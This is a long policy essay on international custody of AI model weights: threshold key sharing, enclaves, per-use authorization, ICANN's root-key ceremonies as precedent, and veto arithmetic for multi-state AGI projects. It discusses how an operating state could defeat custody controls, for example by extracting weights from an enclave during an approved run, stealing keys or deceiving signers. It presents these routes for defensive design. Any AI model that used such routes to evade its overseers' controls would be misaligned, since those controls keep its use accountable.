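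The operator also sees what goes into the missing layer and what comes out. It could use these examples to train a replacement and then run the model without the site. Scher and Thiergart therefore require that the missing computation be very difficult to reverse-engineer or replace. The site must also resist theft by insiders, including people working for the host state. Scher and Thiergart rate the design's feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

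It would also be hard to check the purpose of a run, because the site receives intermediate numbers, and a classifier would need text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator also send the inputs and outputs, and that the site rerun a small fraction of the work with the full model to see whether the results match. The site would then need the whole model, which would make it a much more attractive target.

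### The Weight Custody Manifest

In 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave-based computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft specification with accompanying software for releasing model keys to approved enclaves. It is meant for AI companies whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own servers. The customer is therefore the operator, and the company that built the model wants to control its use.

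The builder and a custodian both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and states which software and hardware may use them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article by Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, the key broker must also have its own record of which manifest to trust. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could write a permissive manifest and sign it with its own keys. The builder and custodian settle the rules in advance by signing, and the broker's software then decides each request automatically.

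Authorization must be renewed at a set interval. If a renewal does not arrive in time, the specification requires the software in the enclave to stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a real machine has erased its memory.

The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels: 32 on the manifest's signatures, 37 on the release decision, 12 on custody while the model runs, and 10 on models derived from the original. The reference software passed them all. In a separate demonstration, Siddique gave the broker an approved software fingerprint and received a placeholder key. When he changed the fingerprint, the broker refused the request.

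The tests and the demonstration ran without a real enclave and used synthetic attestation evidence. The test suite also skipped the cryptographic checks for AI chips. The results are still useful as a check on the broker's logic, where an error could release a key to the wrong software. But a state trying to defeat the system would probably attack the hardware, and the tests did not examine how well the hardware would resist.

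OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 AI chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Help Net Security reports the company's claim that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This would matter to custodians from rival states, because if they can build a program from its published source and get exactly the same files, they can calculate the fingerprint to expect without trusting the vendor.

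### A trial with two approvals

The UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tested joint approval on a real enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the institute evaluated a model Anthropic supplied without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

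Anthropic put the model in the enclave, and the institute added a set of biology questions. Each party could approve or deny the computations needed for the evaluation. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions, and the institute could not read the model's weights. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

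The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and questions from a public dataset called CAMEL Biology, so neither side had anything to gain by cheating. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a program and require both their approvals to run it, but much weaker evidence about a leading model that a state wants to use every day for years and has strong reasons to steal.

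Beers and Toner say that the basic research problems are solved but that the largest models will require significant engineering. One difficulty is that such models run on many chips. Scher and Thiergart reported in late 2024 that NVIDIA's enclave mode for the H100 worked only with a single chip. A multi-chip enclave must also protect the numbers passing between chips, and the custodians need attestation from every chip that handles the weights.

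### Cloud services with outside keys

Cloud companies already let customers make decryption depend on an outside party. With Google's External Key Manager or Amazon's external key stores, a customer can keep an encryption key in a service that the cloud company does not control. The cloud company encrypts the customer's files with a data key, then encrypts that data key so that it cannot be decrypted without the outside service. When a program needs the files, the cloud company sends the encrypted data key to the outside service, which either helps decrypt it or refuses.

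Google can attach a reason code to each request. There are separate codes, for example, for the customer's own use of its data, support work that the customer asked for, and a third party's legal demand. The customer can set rules that accept some reasons and reject others. But Google supplies the code, so the outside service learns only what Google says it is doing. Custodians of a restricted model would have the same problem if they relied on the operator's description of a run.

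Both companies warn that an outside service can add delay and that the customer's data becomes unavailable if the service fails. If the customer permanently loses the outside key, the cloud company cannot recover the data. Programs often need an answer in a fraction of a second, so software at the outside service must apply the customer's rules without waiting for a person.

These services share the limitation of a released model key. After the outside service has helped to open a data key, the cloud company's systems may keep that key in memory to avoid asking again for every operation. If a customer switches off its key service, some programs may therefore keep working until they next need to open the data key.

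### Hardware designed for custody

Per-use authorization would be much more credible if the operator could not extract the weights from the machine running them. The agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 ranks better use of existing enclaves fourth in importance and the secure weight module, the proposed AI processor in a tamper-resistant casing, eighth. More than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society helped to rank the priorities.

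The readable weights would stay inside the module during a run. If designed to, the module could also check the custodians' approvals, track the time allowed and erase the weights when the run ends. A model too large for one module would need several, with encrypted connections between them.

Using hardware from several manufacturers would make the custodians' work harder. Gekker and colleagues write that enclaves such as AMD's and NVIDIA's share no common attestation standard for checking that they are secure and working as intended. Custodians from different countries might therefore need separate software and expertise for each type of chip. The operator's engineers would also find it harder to investigate faults and suspected attacks, because an enclave that keeps everyone out stops them from inspecting its memory.

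In Petrie and Aarne's design for supervised AI chips, controls on future use require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract its keys. The design also requires false alarms to be rare, because each one would ruin an expensive chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with the supervising processor and its enclosure built in would displace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on them. Adding the processor and enclosure to existing chips would be quicker, but might make it easier for an attacker to separate them from the chips they were supposed to control.

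## A working precedent: the internet's root key

The key at the top of the internet's naming system has had both kinds of custodian since 2010. One group must attend whenever the key signs anything, and another can help restore it from a backup. The organisation that keeps the key has also publicly described what happened when a safe jammed, when custodians could not travel, and when one of them died.

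### What the root key does

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Machines called resolvers look up the answers for users. The original design gives little protection against forged answers, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), so an attacker can send people to a fake website or redirect their email. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that resolvers can check. Resolvers use each level's signatures to verify the keys of the level below, so the root's signatures verify the keys for .org, and those of .org verify the keys for example.org. No higher level exists to verify the root's key, so every resolver that checks signatures must already have the root's public key.

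The private half of that key is formally the root zone key signing key, here called the root key. It is looked after by the IANA staff of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The root key signs only a short list of working keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the root's records day to day. ICANN therefore needs the root key only about four times a year, at events called key ceremonies. ICANN explained in April 2020 that each ceremony normally produces enough signatures for three months. ICANN stores the key in four HSMs, two in El Segundo, California, and two in Culpeper, Virginia.

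### Officers and recovery holders

Each site has seven Crypto Officers, and three of them must take part before an HSM there can use the root key. IANA requires a quorum to stay while the HSM is active. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

Another seven people, the Recovery Key Share Holders, serve both sites. They hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and IANA's policy requires five shares to rebuild it. (Kim Davies, who heads IANA, said four in a talk transcribed in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).) It therefore takes five officers to block the root key's use at one site, but only three recovery holders to block a recovery. A low threshold makes sense for the officers because they must meet every few months. Requiring more of the recovery holders, whom ICANN rarely sees, makes conspiracy harder but also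 makes recovery more likely to fail.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists what each volunteer must do:

| | Crypto Officer | Recovery Key Share Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | A metal key to a deposit box at ICANN's site | A smartcard in a sealed bag |
| Routine travel | One or two ceremonies a year | One ceremony every five years, to test or update the card |
| Yearly proof | None | Evidence that the card and bag are safe, with a signed statement |
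| Emergency | A ceremony about 48 to 72 hours after the announcement | The same |
| Background check | Every five years | Every five years |

The yearly proof shows that a recovery holder still has the card, but the card might no longer work. When Davies spoke in October 2021, ICANN had not tested the cards since issuing them in 2010. It had planned a test for 2020 or 2021, but the pandemic prevented it.

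### Keys, cards and drills

A Crypto Officer's smartcard, which is needed to activate an HSM, stays in a deposit box inside a safe at ICANN's site, so the officer takes home nothing that can activate one. Eklund-Löwinder (2020) explained in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a mailing-list discussion, that the box has two locks. The officer has the key to one, and the ceremony administrator has the key to the other. Activating the HSM also takes a PIN, but every card has the same one, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy.

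Everything needed to use the root key is therefore already in ICANN's building, and a drill can open a deposit box without an officer's metal key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open if too few officers can attend the ceremony and it can't be postponed without the current signatures expiring. If time permits, staff should first try to have the officers send their keys. If they do drill, they must film it and sign statements about it.

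Under the silent-custodian test, the officers don't have full per-use authorization, because ICANN can sign without them. A rule requires their presence, and the locks make it obvious when someone breaks that rule. ICANN's staff would find it much harder to use the key secretly, because they store the cards and HSMs in sealed, numbered bags, stream the ceremonies online, and publish the footage and computer logs. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, said the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the root key if it discovers a break-in.

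The recovery holders are physically better placed to refuse ICANN. They keep their smartcards far from ICANN's sites, typically in a bank's deposit box, so ICANN could not get five shares by drilling open the boxes it houses. ICANN has the encrypted backups but needs the holders' shares to decrypt them, and the holders have no copies. However, if the recovery holders are unavailable after a disaster, the procedure tells staff to generate a new root key, so ICANN can do without them more easily than without the other holders.

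### The jammed safe

ICANN planned to hold its fortieth ceremony in El Segundo on 12 February 2020, to produce the signatures for April to June. The day before, a safe would not open during work to replace its lock. The lock showed that the combination was right, but the bolt did not move. IANA announced in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that there was no risk to the contents and that the ceremony might move to Culpeper. Officers can act only at the site ICANN has assigned them to, so a move would have meant assembling three of Culpeper's officers.

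A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling out the lock, and set off some of its anti-burglary defences. Staff took turns guarding the room, and the visitors stayed in hotels for three extra nights, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Davies later listed the worries of those two days: nobody could see what had broken, the locksmith might tire, and the officers might have to fly home before the safe was open, which would have left ICANN with working equipment but no quorum.

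*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported on Saturday 15 February that the safe was open and the ceremony would start that afternoon, California time. The ceremony was four days late by Davies's count, and it was the first in ten years to miss its date. Users noticed nothing because the new signatures were for a period that began six weeks later.

### The ceremony without officers

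The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April. Davies wrote in the mailing-list discussion that by late March some participants had withdrawn and others could not find flights. Moonesamy, one of the volunteers, lived in a country that had suspended flights abroad. ICANN had spread the volunteers around the world to make conspiracy harder, but during the pandemic this also made it harder for them to attend.

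ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), from a special board meeting on 16 April, set out four options in order of preference. The first was to hold the ceremony as planned. The second was to use only officers living in the United States, but only three of Culpeper's officers lived there, so a single illness would have stopped the ceremony. The third was to have staff in the Los Angeles area hold it in El Segundo with no officers in the room. The last resort was to stop signing the root and try to persuade resolver operators everywhere to turn off their checks. Without new signatures or such a campaign, the checks would begin to fail in July and many people would lose access to websites.

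Myasoedov (2020) objected to the third option on the mailing list, writing that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. He accepted that the equipment would work without the officers, but he was concerned that they were outsiders' only reason to trust the ceremony.

Davies answered that ICANN might have no choice, and the officers would watch over their credentials by video and could interrupt. In a second message, Davies argued that trust should never have rested on the officers alone. An outside firm had audited the process every year since 2010 without reservations, anyone could watch the ceremonies, and ICANN published the software and records. The board acknowledged that the third option might weaken trust, but it authorised the whole plan because failing to hold a ceremony would have been far worse.

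Four of the seven officers wrapped their metal keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different employees. The employees kept the bags sealed until the ceremony so that each officer could see on video that the key had arrived untouched. Seven people were in the facility on 23 April. The officers joined a private video call, and the auditor watched the public stream.

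The officers had consented by sending their keys, so ICANN did not have to drill any deposit boxes. But once the keys were in Los Angeles, the officers could no longer physically prevent a signature. If an officer had objected on the call and the staff had carried on, the officer could only have told the public. ICANN also needed permission to enter its own facility, and it had discussed this with the US government. Both of its sites are in the United States, so American restrictions could have closed both at once.

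IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records signatures for three quarters, from July 2020 to March 2021, instead of the usual one. ICANN kept the later signatures in secure storage and gave them to Verisign as each quarter approached. The officers in effect approved nine months of use in one morning, so no one needed to travel again until early 2021. IANA's current policy treats this as an exception. A signature is valid for at most 21 days and normally may not expire more than 180 days ahead. A later expiry requires agreement between ICANN's and Verisign's key operations and approval from senior managers at both.

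### A missing recovery share

A year later, in April 2021, Dan Kaminsky died, who had held a recovery share since the first ceremony. He was a security researcher whose discoveries had helped make the case for signing the root. He had kept the share's location secret, as his role required, so neither ICANN nor his family knew where it was.

ICANN waited a few weeks before contacting his relatives, whom it found partly through press interviews. It then contacted his lawyer. They concluded that the card was probably in a bank in New York, although he had been living in San Francisco. Settling his estate and getting access to the bank took many months. His family then flew to New York, had the deposit box drilled, and found the card in the sealed bag he had received in 2010.

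Six shares were still enough for a recovery. ICANN pursued the seventh because issuing a new set would have required all seven holders to meet in person during the pandemic. In the discussion after Davies's talk, the internet engineer Steve Crocker suggested recording where each holder keeps the card and encrypting the record so that several people must cooperate to read it. He had also once estimated how many custodians a scheme would need to make both conspiracy and mass absence as unlikely as its designers might want, and the number was enormously larger than those in use.

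No emergency had ever required the recovery holders, and Davies could think of few that would. The encrypted backups are stored in the same buildings as the HSMs, so an event that destroyed all four HSMs would probably destroy the backups too. He wondered whether to move the backups elsewhere or build a third site. An operator could easily make the same mistake with a model key by paying for five distant custodians but keeping the encrypted backup in the same room as the HSM.

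### Where a model key differs

ICANN can replace a lost root key because no data is encrypted with it. ICANN can generate a new key and publish its public half, but not all resolvers would adopt it quickly. Resolvers normally accept a new root key automatically only if the old key has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. A lost key cannot sign its successor, so many resolvers would need to get the new key through a software update or from a technician.

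Replacing the root key is slow even when planned. ICANN first published the current key in the DNS on 11 January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and began signing with it 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. By July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report such data had adopted it, according to ICANN. The switch went to plan, though ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the Japanese registry. ICANN is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

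A new key would not help a model's operator, because it cannot open files encrypted with the old one. Recovery custodians are a convenience for ICANN, but a model's operator might depend on its own completely, so the card test every five years and the backup's location would matter much more to the operator than to ICANN.

Theft of a model also has more lasting consequences than theft of the root key. If someone misuses the root key, ICANN can replace it, and the stolen key is useless once resolvers stop trusting it. This is why ICANN can tolerate deposit boxes that its own staff can drill open. A state that drilled open the custodians' boxes and extracted a restricted model would keep the model. The other states would learn from the cameras that the agreement had failed, but they could not get the weights back. Custodians who are meant to be able to refuse a state should therefore keep their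 credentials outside its territory, as the recovery holders keep theirs outside ICANN's sites. However, a missing custodian's credentials may then take months to find, as Kaminsky's did.

The root key can also stay unused between ceremonies, because the signatures it makes work for weeks without it. The enclave in the earlier example, which restarts every ten days, would need the model key about 36 times a year, while the root key needs four ceremonies. Signatures are also safer to hand over early than a model key. ICANN's staff could publish the nine months of signatures they made in April 2020, but could not use them to sign anything else. An operator that received a model key nine months early could use the model for any purpose the enclave's software allowed.

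ICANN and its officers both want a valid signature on time. Their difficulties came from a lock, a pandemic and a death, and the officers who could not travel in 2020 helped staff proceed without them. Custodians appointed by a rival state might welcome an excuse to stay away. The 48-to-72-hour emergency target depends on volunteers willing to board a plane, which an agreement between rivals could not count on.

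Finally, the officers approve a public act that follows a script. They can read every step beforehand and compare a fingerprint of Verisign's request with the one on the screen, and anyone can check the resulting signatures. They don't have to judge whether ICANN has a good reason to sign. A state asking a restricted model about a weakness in its own defences would not publish the question in a script or stream the answer. Davies could tell Myasoedov that audits and cameras would make up for the officers' absence. A state that kept its runs secret could offer much less such reassurance, so its rivals would have to rely far more on the custodians themselves.

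## How much control each arrangement gives

ICANN's rules require officers at every signing, but its staff can drill open the officers' boxes and sign without them. The custodians of a restricted model likewise control only what the operator cannot do alone. They control almost nothing if they are needed only for recovery. If they must authorize each use, their control depends on the action, since they may be able to stop a model from starting but not stop someone from misusing it an hour later.

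### What custodians can prevent

| Act by the operator | Can recovery-only custodians prevent it? | Can per-use custodians prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an ordinary run | No | Yes, once earlier approvals have expired |
| Using an approved run for a prohibited purpose | No | Only if the enclave's software detects and blocks it |
| Secretly copying the readable weights | No | Yes, while the enclave and its software remain secure |
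| Retraining the model | No | Yes, if the approved software cannot retrain it |
| Running the model after breaking the agreement | No | Yes, once the current approval expires, unless the operator has already extracted the weights |
| Running an old unencrypted copy | No | No |

Recovery-only custodians cannot prevent any of these acts because the operator has a working model key and can use it on any machine. If they discovered a violation, they could destroy their shares, but the operator would lose only its backup and could make another.

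Per-use custodians have the most power before a run begins. Suppose they approve a month of medical research and the operator spends a week of it planning an attack on another country's power grid. The enclave already has the key, so if the custodians find out, they can only refuse to approve the next month.

Secret copying may require the operator to defeat only one enclave. Training a forbidden model would take many compromised chips, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of AI chips with supervising processors. Inspections are more likely to catch tampering when more chips are altered. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with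 0.1 per cent if it had tampered with a single chip. They would also assign chips to customers at random, so that the state could not count on receiving the one it had altered.

Retraining is harder to control because the operator may have good reasons to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that enclaves could in principle protect a model throughout training and use. But training inside them would require larger changes to a company's infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults. The enclave's software would also have to encrypt the new weights under a key that the custodians control. Otherwise, one approved retraining run would give the operator an unrestricted model. Even without retraining, an operator could train a different model on this one's answers, and the custodians would have no key to it.

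Refusing approval is most useful after the operator breaks the agreement. When the last approval expires, the enclave erases the key and the readable weights, so the operator gains nothing by breaking into the enclave after that. An operator that planned to leave the agreement would therefore extract the weights during an approved run, before announcing its departure.

An unencrypted copy defeats both arrangements, because it runs without any key. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring a model's use works only if it covers every place where the model runs. They recommend keeping the weights at a few sites from training onwards, under security that other states can verify and that protects against the operator's own staff. This is much easier to arrange for a future model than for one that already exists. If a company trained a model on ordinary servers and encrypted it a year later, the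 custodians would have to take its word that it had deleted every earlier copy.

### The blocking minority

If b of the n custodians refuse, the remaining n − b can still act if they number at least t. The refusal succeeds only when n − b is less than t, which means b must be greater than n − t. The blocking minority is the smallest such b, which is n − t + 1.

The quorum and the blocking minority always add up to n + 1, so raising the quorum by one lowers the blocking minority by one, as the figures for nine custodians show.

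| Custodians needed to approve | Custodians needed to block |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

A higher quorum makes misuse harder, because more custodians must conspire to rebuild the key or approve a forbidden run. It also makes obstruction easier, because fewer refusals are enough to block a recovery or a run. Shamir had both effects in mind in 1979 when he recommended his method for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" and warned that giving each member a veto could paralyse such a group.

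Powerful states may insist on a veto anyway. Aarne and Petrie consider who should approve new rules for AI chips, and they expect any major state to demand enough votes to block a change on its own. Without them, the others could combine to slow down the type of chip that state uses, or to make it share its technology. (They put the blocking share at n − k votes, where k is the number needed to approve, but this is one too few. If two of five refuse under a three-vote rule, the other three can still act.)

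A veto also lets a state demand concessions in return for its consent. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this, because a state that was behind in AI could press the leader to slow down or share its models. They do not expect states to use such a veto regularly. The danger is greatest when one state has secretly defeated the controls on its own chips, because it can then refuse to approve other states' chips without losing anything itself. If several states ran a restricted model under the same custodians, a state that had extracted the weights would have the same incentive to refuse approval.

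Aarne and Petrie suggest a lower threshold for extending existing rules than for adopting new ones. A model key with five custodians could similarly require four approvals for a new kind of use and three to renew an existing one. Two custodians could then block a change, but it would take three to stop work already under way. But the lower threshold might also let a small group secretly extend the old rules for itself after everyone had agreed to tighten them.

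### Nine states and one set of weights

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a quorum of states for an AI model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note from the research organisation Forethought. A group of countries would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and would ban its members from training rival models outside the project. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

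The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and the founders could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed. If each founder counts equally, six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could block decryption.

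The United States alone could therefore neither unlock the weights nor keep them locked. Even with the four other English-speaking founders, it would be one short of a quorum. Those four could block an unlocking on their own, as could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together. Six of the other eight founders could unlock the model against American wishes. They would also need the encrypted files, which they might have because half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

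Under the project's voting rules, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry most decisions and to block any proposal that needed two-thirds. Releasing weights and deploying a model would be "major decisions", which need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore vote down a deployment, but six other founders could still decrypt the model.

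The draft treaty in the appendix omits the separate test for founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The eight smaller founders would together hold 15 per cent of the equity, so the United States and later investors could outvote them all. Any four of the eight could still prevent decryption by withholding their parts of the key.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill bases his plan, gave its largest member a veto. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia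 and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

A key can have a similar balance if the largest member receives several shares. Shamir describes a company president with three shares, vice-presidents with two and other executives with one. If the United States had four shares, the eight other founders had one each, and decryption took nine, the others could not unlock the model without the United States. The United States would need five partners, so any four could block it. But a concession like Intelsat's after 60 days would be harder to copy, because the threshold stays fixed until the custodians issue new shares.

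### Agreement once or every time

MacAskill does not make clear whether the founders must agree once or for every use. In the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the footnote to his sentence about decryption (footnote 9) reads in full: "For example, using Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method."

Shamir's method works for either arrangement. In one of his examples, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so the next cheque needs three cards again. If the machine keeps the key instead, it can sign all future cheques without further approval.

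Threshold decryption needs a new quorum for each decryption, because nobody rebuilds the key. *HE-OFT* (2026), a design for organisations adapting an AI model together without sharing their data, uses this method. It also lets a quorum convert encrypted data so that only one chosen participant can read it, which the founders could use to send the model to a single approved enclave. But if the founders decrypted the weights once and left them readable on a server, the server could run the model indefinitely without another quorum.

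The difference matters because MacAskill wants encryption to protect the model if the United States seizes the data centres after the project has created AGI. Suppose six founders agree to decrypt the model for its launch, and American forces take over the data centres a month later. If that single agreement was enough to keep the model running, the machines already hold the decrypted weights, and the other founders can't protect them by withholding their parts of the key. Encryption would have protected the model only before its launch, and perhaps not even then if the project had trained it outside an enclave.

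If the founders had to renew their agreement every month, the captured model would stop working within a month, provided that the hardware resisted attack. But at least six governments would have to agree twelve times a year to keep an existing service running, and any four could shut it down. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, in which the United States can make most decisions by simple majority. MacAskill's purpose therefore suggests requiring agreement for every use, but his voting rules suggest requiring it only once for each deployment.

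MacAskill also proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches at the data centres. A kill switch could stop a model whose key the founders had already released. However, he adds in footnote 8 that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this", and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the AI chips it owned. The United States could then keep running the model on its own chips.

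### What an approval is worth

Requiring six signatures for every run restrains the operator only as far as the signers understand what they are approving. A custodian who sees only the model's name and the software's fingerprint cannot judge the purpose of a run. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for checking an AI service's answers by running the same requests again. Its key holders release their shares once an enclave proves that it is running approved code, but the same code can answer a question about crop disease or about a neighbouring country's air defences.

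More information about the computation would not always reveal its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for weaknesses. The chip performs the same work whether the user wants to fix the weaknesses or exploit them.

A formal approval is a valid signature from someone entitled to give it. An informed approval also requires the signer to know what the signature allows. Cryptography can prove that enough custodians signed, but not that they understood the request.

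The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 because of this difference. It kept some of its customers' money in an offline wallet that needed several people's signatures. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Bybit (2025) reported that day that an attacker had disguised the transaction and gained control of the wallet. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

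The signatures were genuine and met the quorum. Five days later, the exchange, Bybit, announced that investigators it had hired had concluded that the attacker broke into the company that supplied the wallet software. Every signer relied on that company to show them what they were signing. Raising the quorum would probably not have helped, because an additional signer would have seen the same false screen.

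Custodians of a model key could reduce this risk by using separately built software to display and check each request, so that a state trying to deceive them would have to defeat several systems at once. Accurate displays would solve only part of the problem. Bybit's signers were approving one transaction whose effects were fixed when they signed, but a custodian who approves a month of use cannot check the operator's questions, because nobody has written them yet.

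A formal approval can still be useful if the custodians judge the operator's conduct instead of the individual run. They could refuse to renew an approval after an inspector found an undeclared data centre or an intelligence service found evidence of a prohibited attack. The refusal would penalise a violation that someone else had discovered, so the custodians would not need to understand any particular run.

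### The case for weaker control

A powerful operator may accept only an arrangement that gives custodians little power. MacAskill's plan is for a project among friendly countries, yet he doubts that the United States would tolerate its allies holding a kill switch. A rival's veto would be even harder to accept. With recovery-only custody, the operator gives up much less. It keeps its working key and can ignore the custodians until it needs them, so no custodian can demand concessions by threatening to stop the operator's work.

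Recovery-only custody could also protect the operator's partners. Suppose several countries pay for a model and one of them runs it for the rest. The partners might reasonably fear losing access after a change of government, especially since the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users. Each partner could keep machines that can run the model and an encrypted copy of the weights. The agreement could then require the custodians to give a partner the key if the host cut off its access, just as they would for a host that had lost its own key. This would work only if the host appointed too few custodians to block it, and if the partners' copies and the custodians' backup were up to date.

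Aarne and Petrie consider chips that would refuse to run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other states. They conclude that this rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. Recovery custodians could fill that role. They would limit the host's power to exclude its partners, but they could not control how the host used the model.

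One objection to recovery-only custody is that it adds no restraint on the state that runs the model, which is what an agreement to restrict a model is supposed to do. Guaranteeing partners access could even weaken the restriction, because a partner that recovered the key could run, copy and retrain the model as freely as the host. Scher and Thiergart want the weights at as few sites as possible, but this arrangement would deliberately put copies at more sites.

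Supporters of recovery-only custody could answer that restraint can come from elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which AI chips only provide evidence of how states use them, and other states punish violations by political or economic means. Recovery-only custody is compatible with such an agreement but does nothing to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement without built-in enforcement could collapse suddenly, with each state rushing to do what the agreement had forbidden. A working per-use system would slow an operator that had not already extracted the weights, because the operator would have to extract them before its last approval expired. Under recovery-only custody, the operator could start a forbidden run immediately with the key it already had.

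## What the operator must reveal and what a custodian can infer

An operator that needs approval for every run must show outsiders enough to approve it. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Rivals can exploit what a state reveals to prove that it is keeping an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, perhaps including trade secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

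### Standing intrusions

The operator must accept some intrusions whether or not it is running the model. The last column below assumes that partner states also rely on the backup in case the operator cuts them off.

| Intrusion | Per-use authorization | Recovery-only custody that other states rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting hardware | Every machine that handles the readable weights | The operator's HSM and the spare for rehearsals |
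| Reviewing software | All the enclave software that handles the weights | The code that makes and restores backups |
| Approving updates | Every change to the software's fingerprint | Changes to the backup code |
| A link to the operator's site | Necessary for each approval | Unnecessary, because couriers can carry backups |
| Keeping logs | Requests, approvals and attestations | Backups, share checks and rehearsals |

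An operator that wants a backup only for itself can avoid everything in the last column. Partners who depend on the backup need evidence that it can decrypt the current weights, so someone they trust should watch a rehearsal and read the backup code. If that code runs inside the enclave, the reviewers may see the enclave's other software. An operator that wants to keep that software private could make the backups in its HSM instead.

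A rehearsal cannot show that the operator has no secret copy of the model. Harack and colleagues point out that it is much easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. Searching for undeclared copies would require most of the inspections that recovery-only custody avoids.

Per-use authorization requires extensive hardware inspection because one altered machine can leak the weights. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work at the start. They would return when the operator changes its equipment or another state raises a challenge, and also at random times. Tamper-evident seals reveal almost nothing secret about the operator, but an army that depends on its AI chips won't want outsiders to know where they all are. Aarne and Petrie would start inspections earlier, by placing cameras and a representative of each major bloc in the factories that make the supervising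 processors for AI chips. This would extend the intrusion to the operator's suppliers.

Monitoring equipment can also reveal more than its owners intend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses power meters and taps on the connections between chips, some of which inspectors could add to existing hardware. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract data from it, even when the chip is running as a secure enclave. Measuring only total power use over longer periods doesn't pose the same risk, though the totals may still indicate what kind of work the chip is doing.

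Scher and Thiergart report that researchers have classified AI workloads from power and memory use, but not when the operator was trying to disguise them. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code at one data centre to collect labelled examples, which could help them interpret measurements from others.

Software review exposes the operator's engineering methods to assessors, who may remember them. Harack and colleagues note that a computer's memory, unlike an assessor's, can be wiped. Microsoft and Huawei have accepted this risk by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. The operator also continues to reveal information as it updates its software. Each attestation contains the current software's fingerprint, so a custodian can see how quickly the operator installs security fixes and which known flaws remain.

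The link between a secret site and the custodians can help reveal where the site is, even if nobody can read the messages. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a custodian sends a challenge and receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the site is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can make this estimate less precise by delaying its answers or sending them through a relay.

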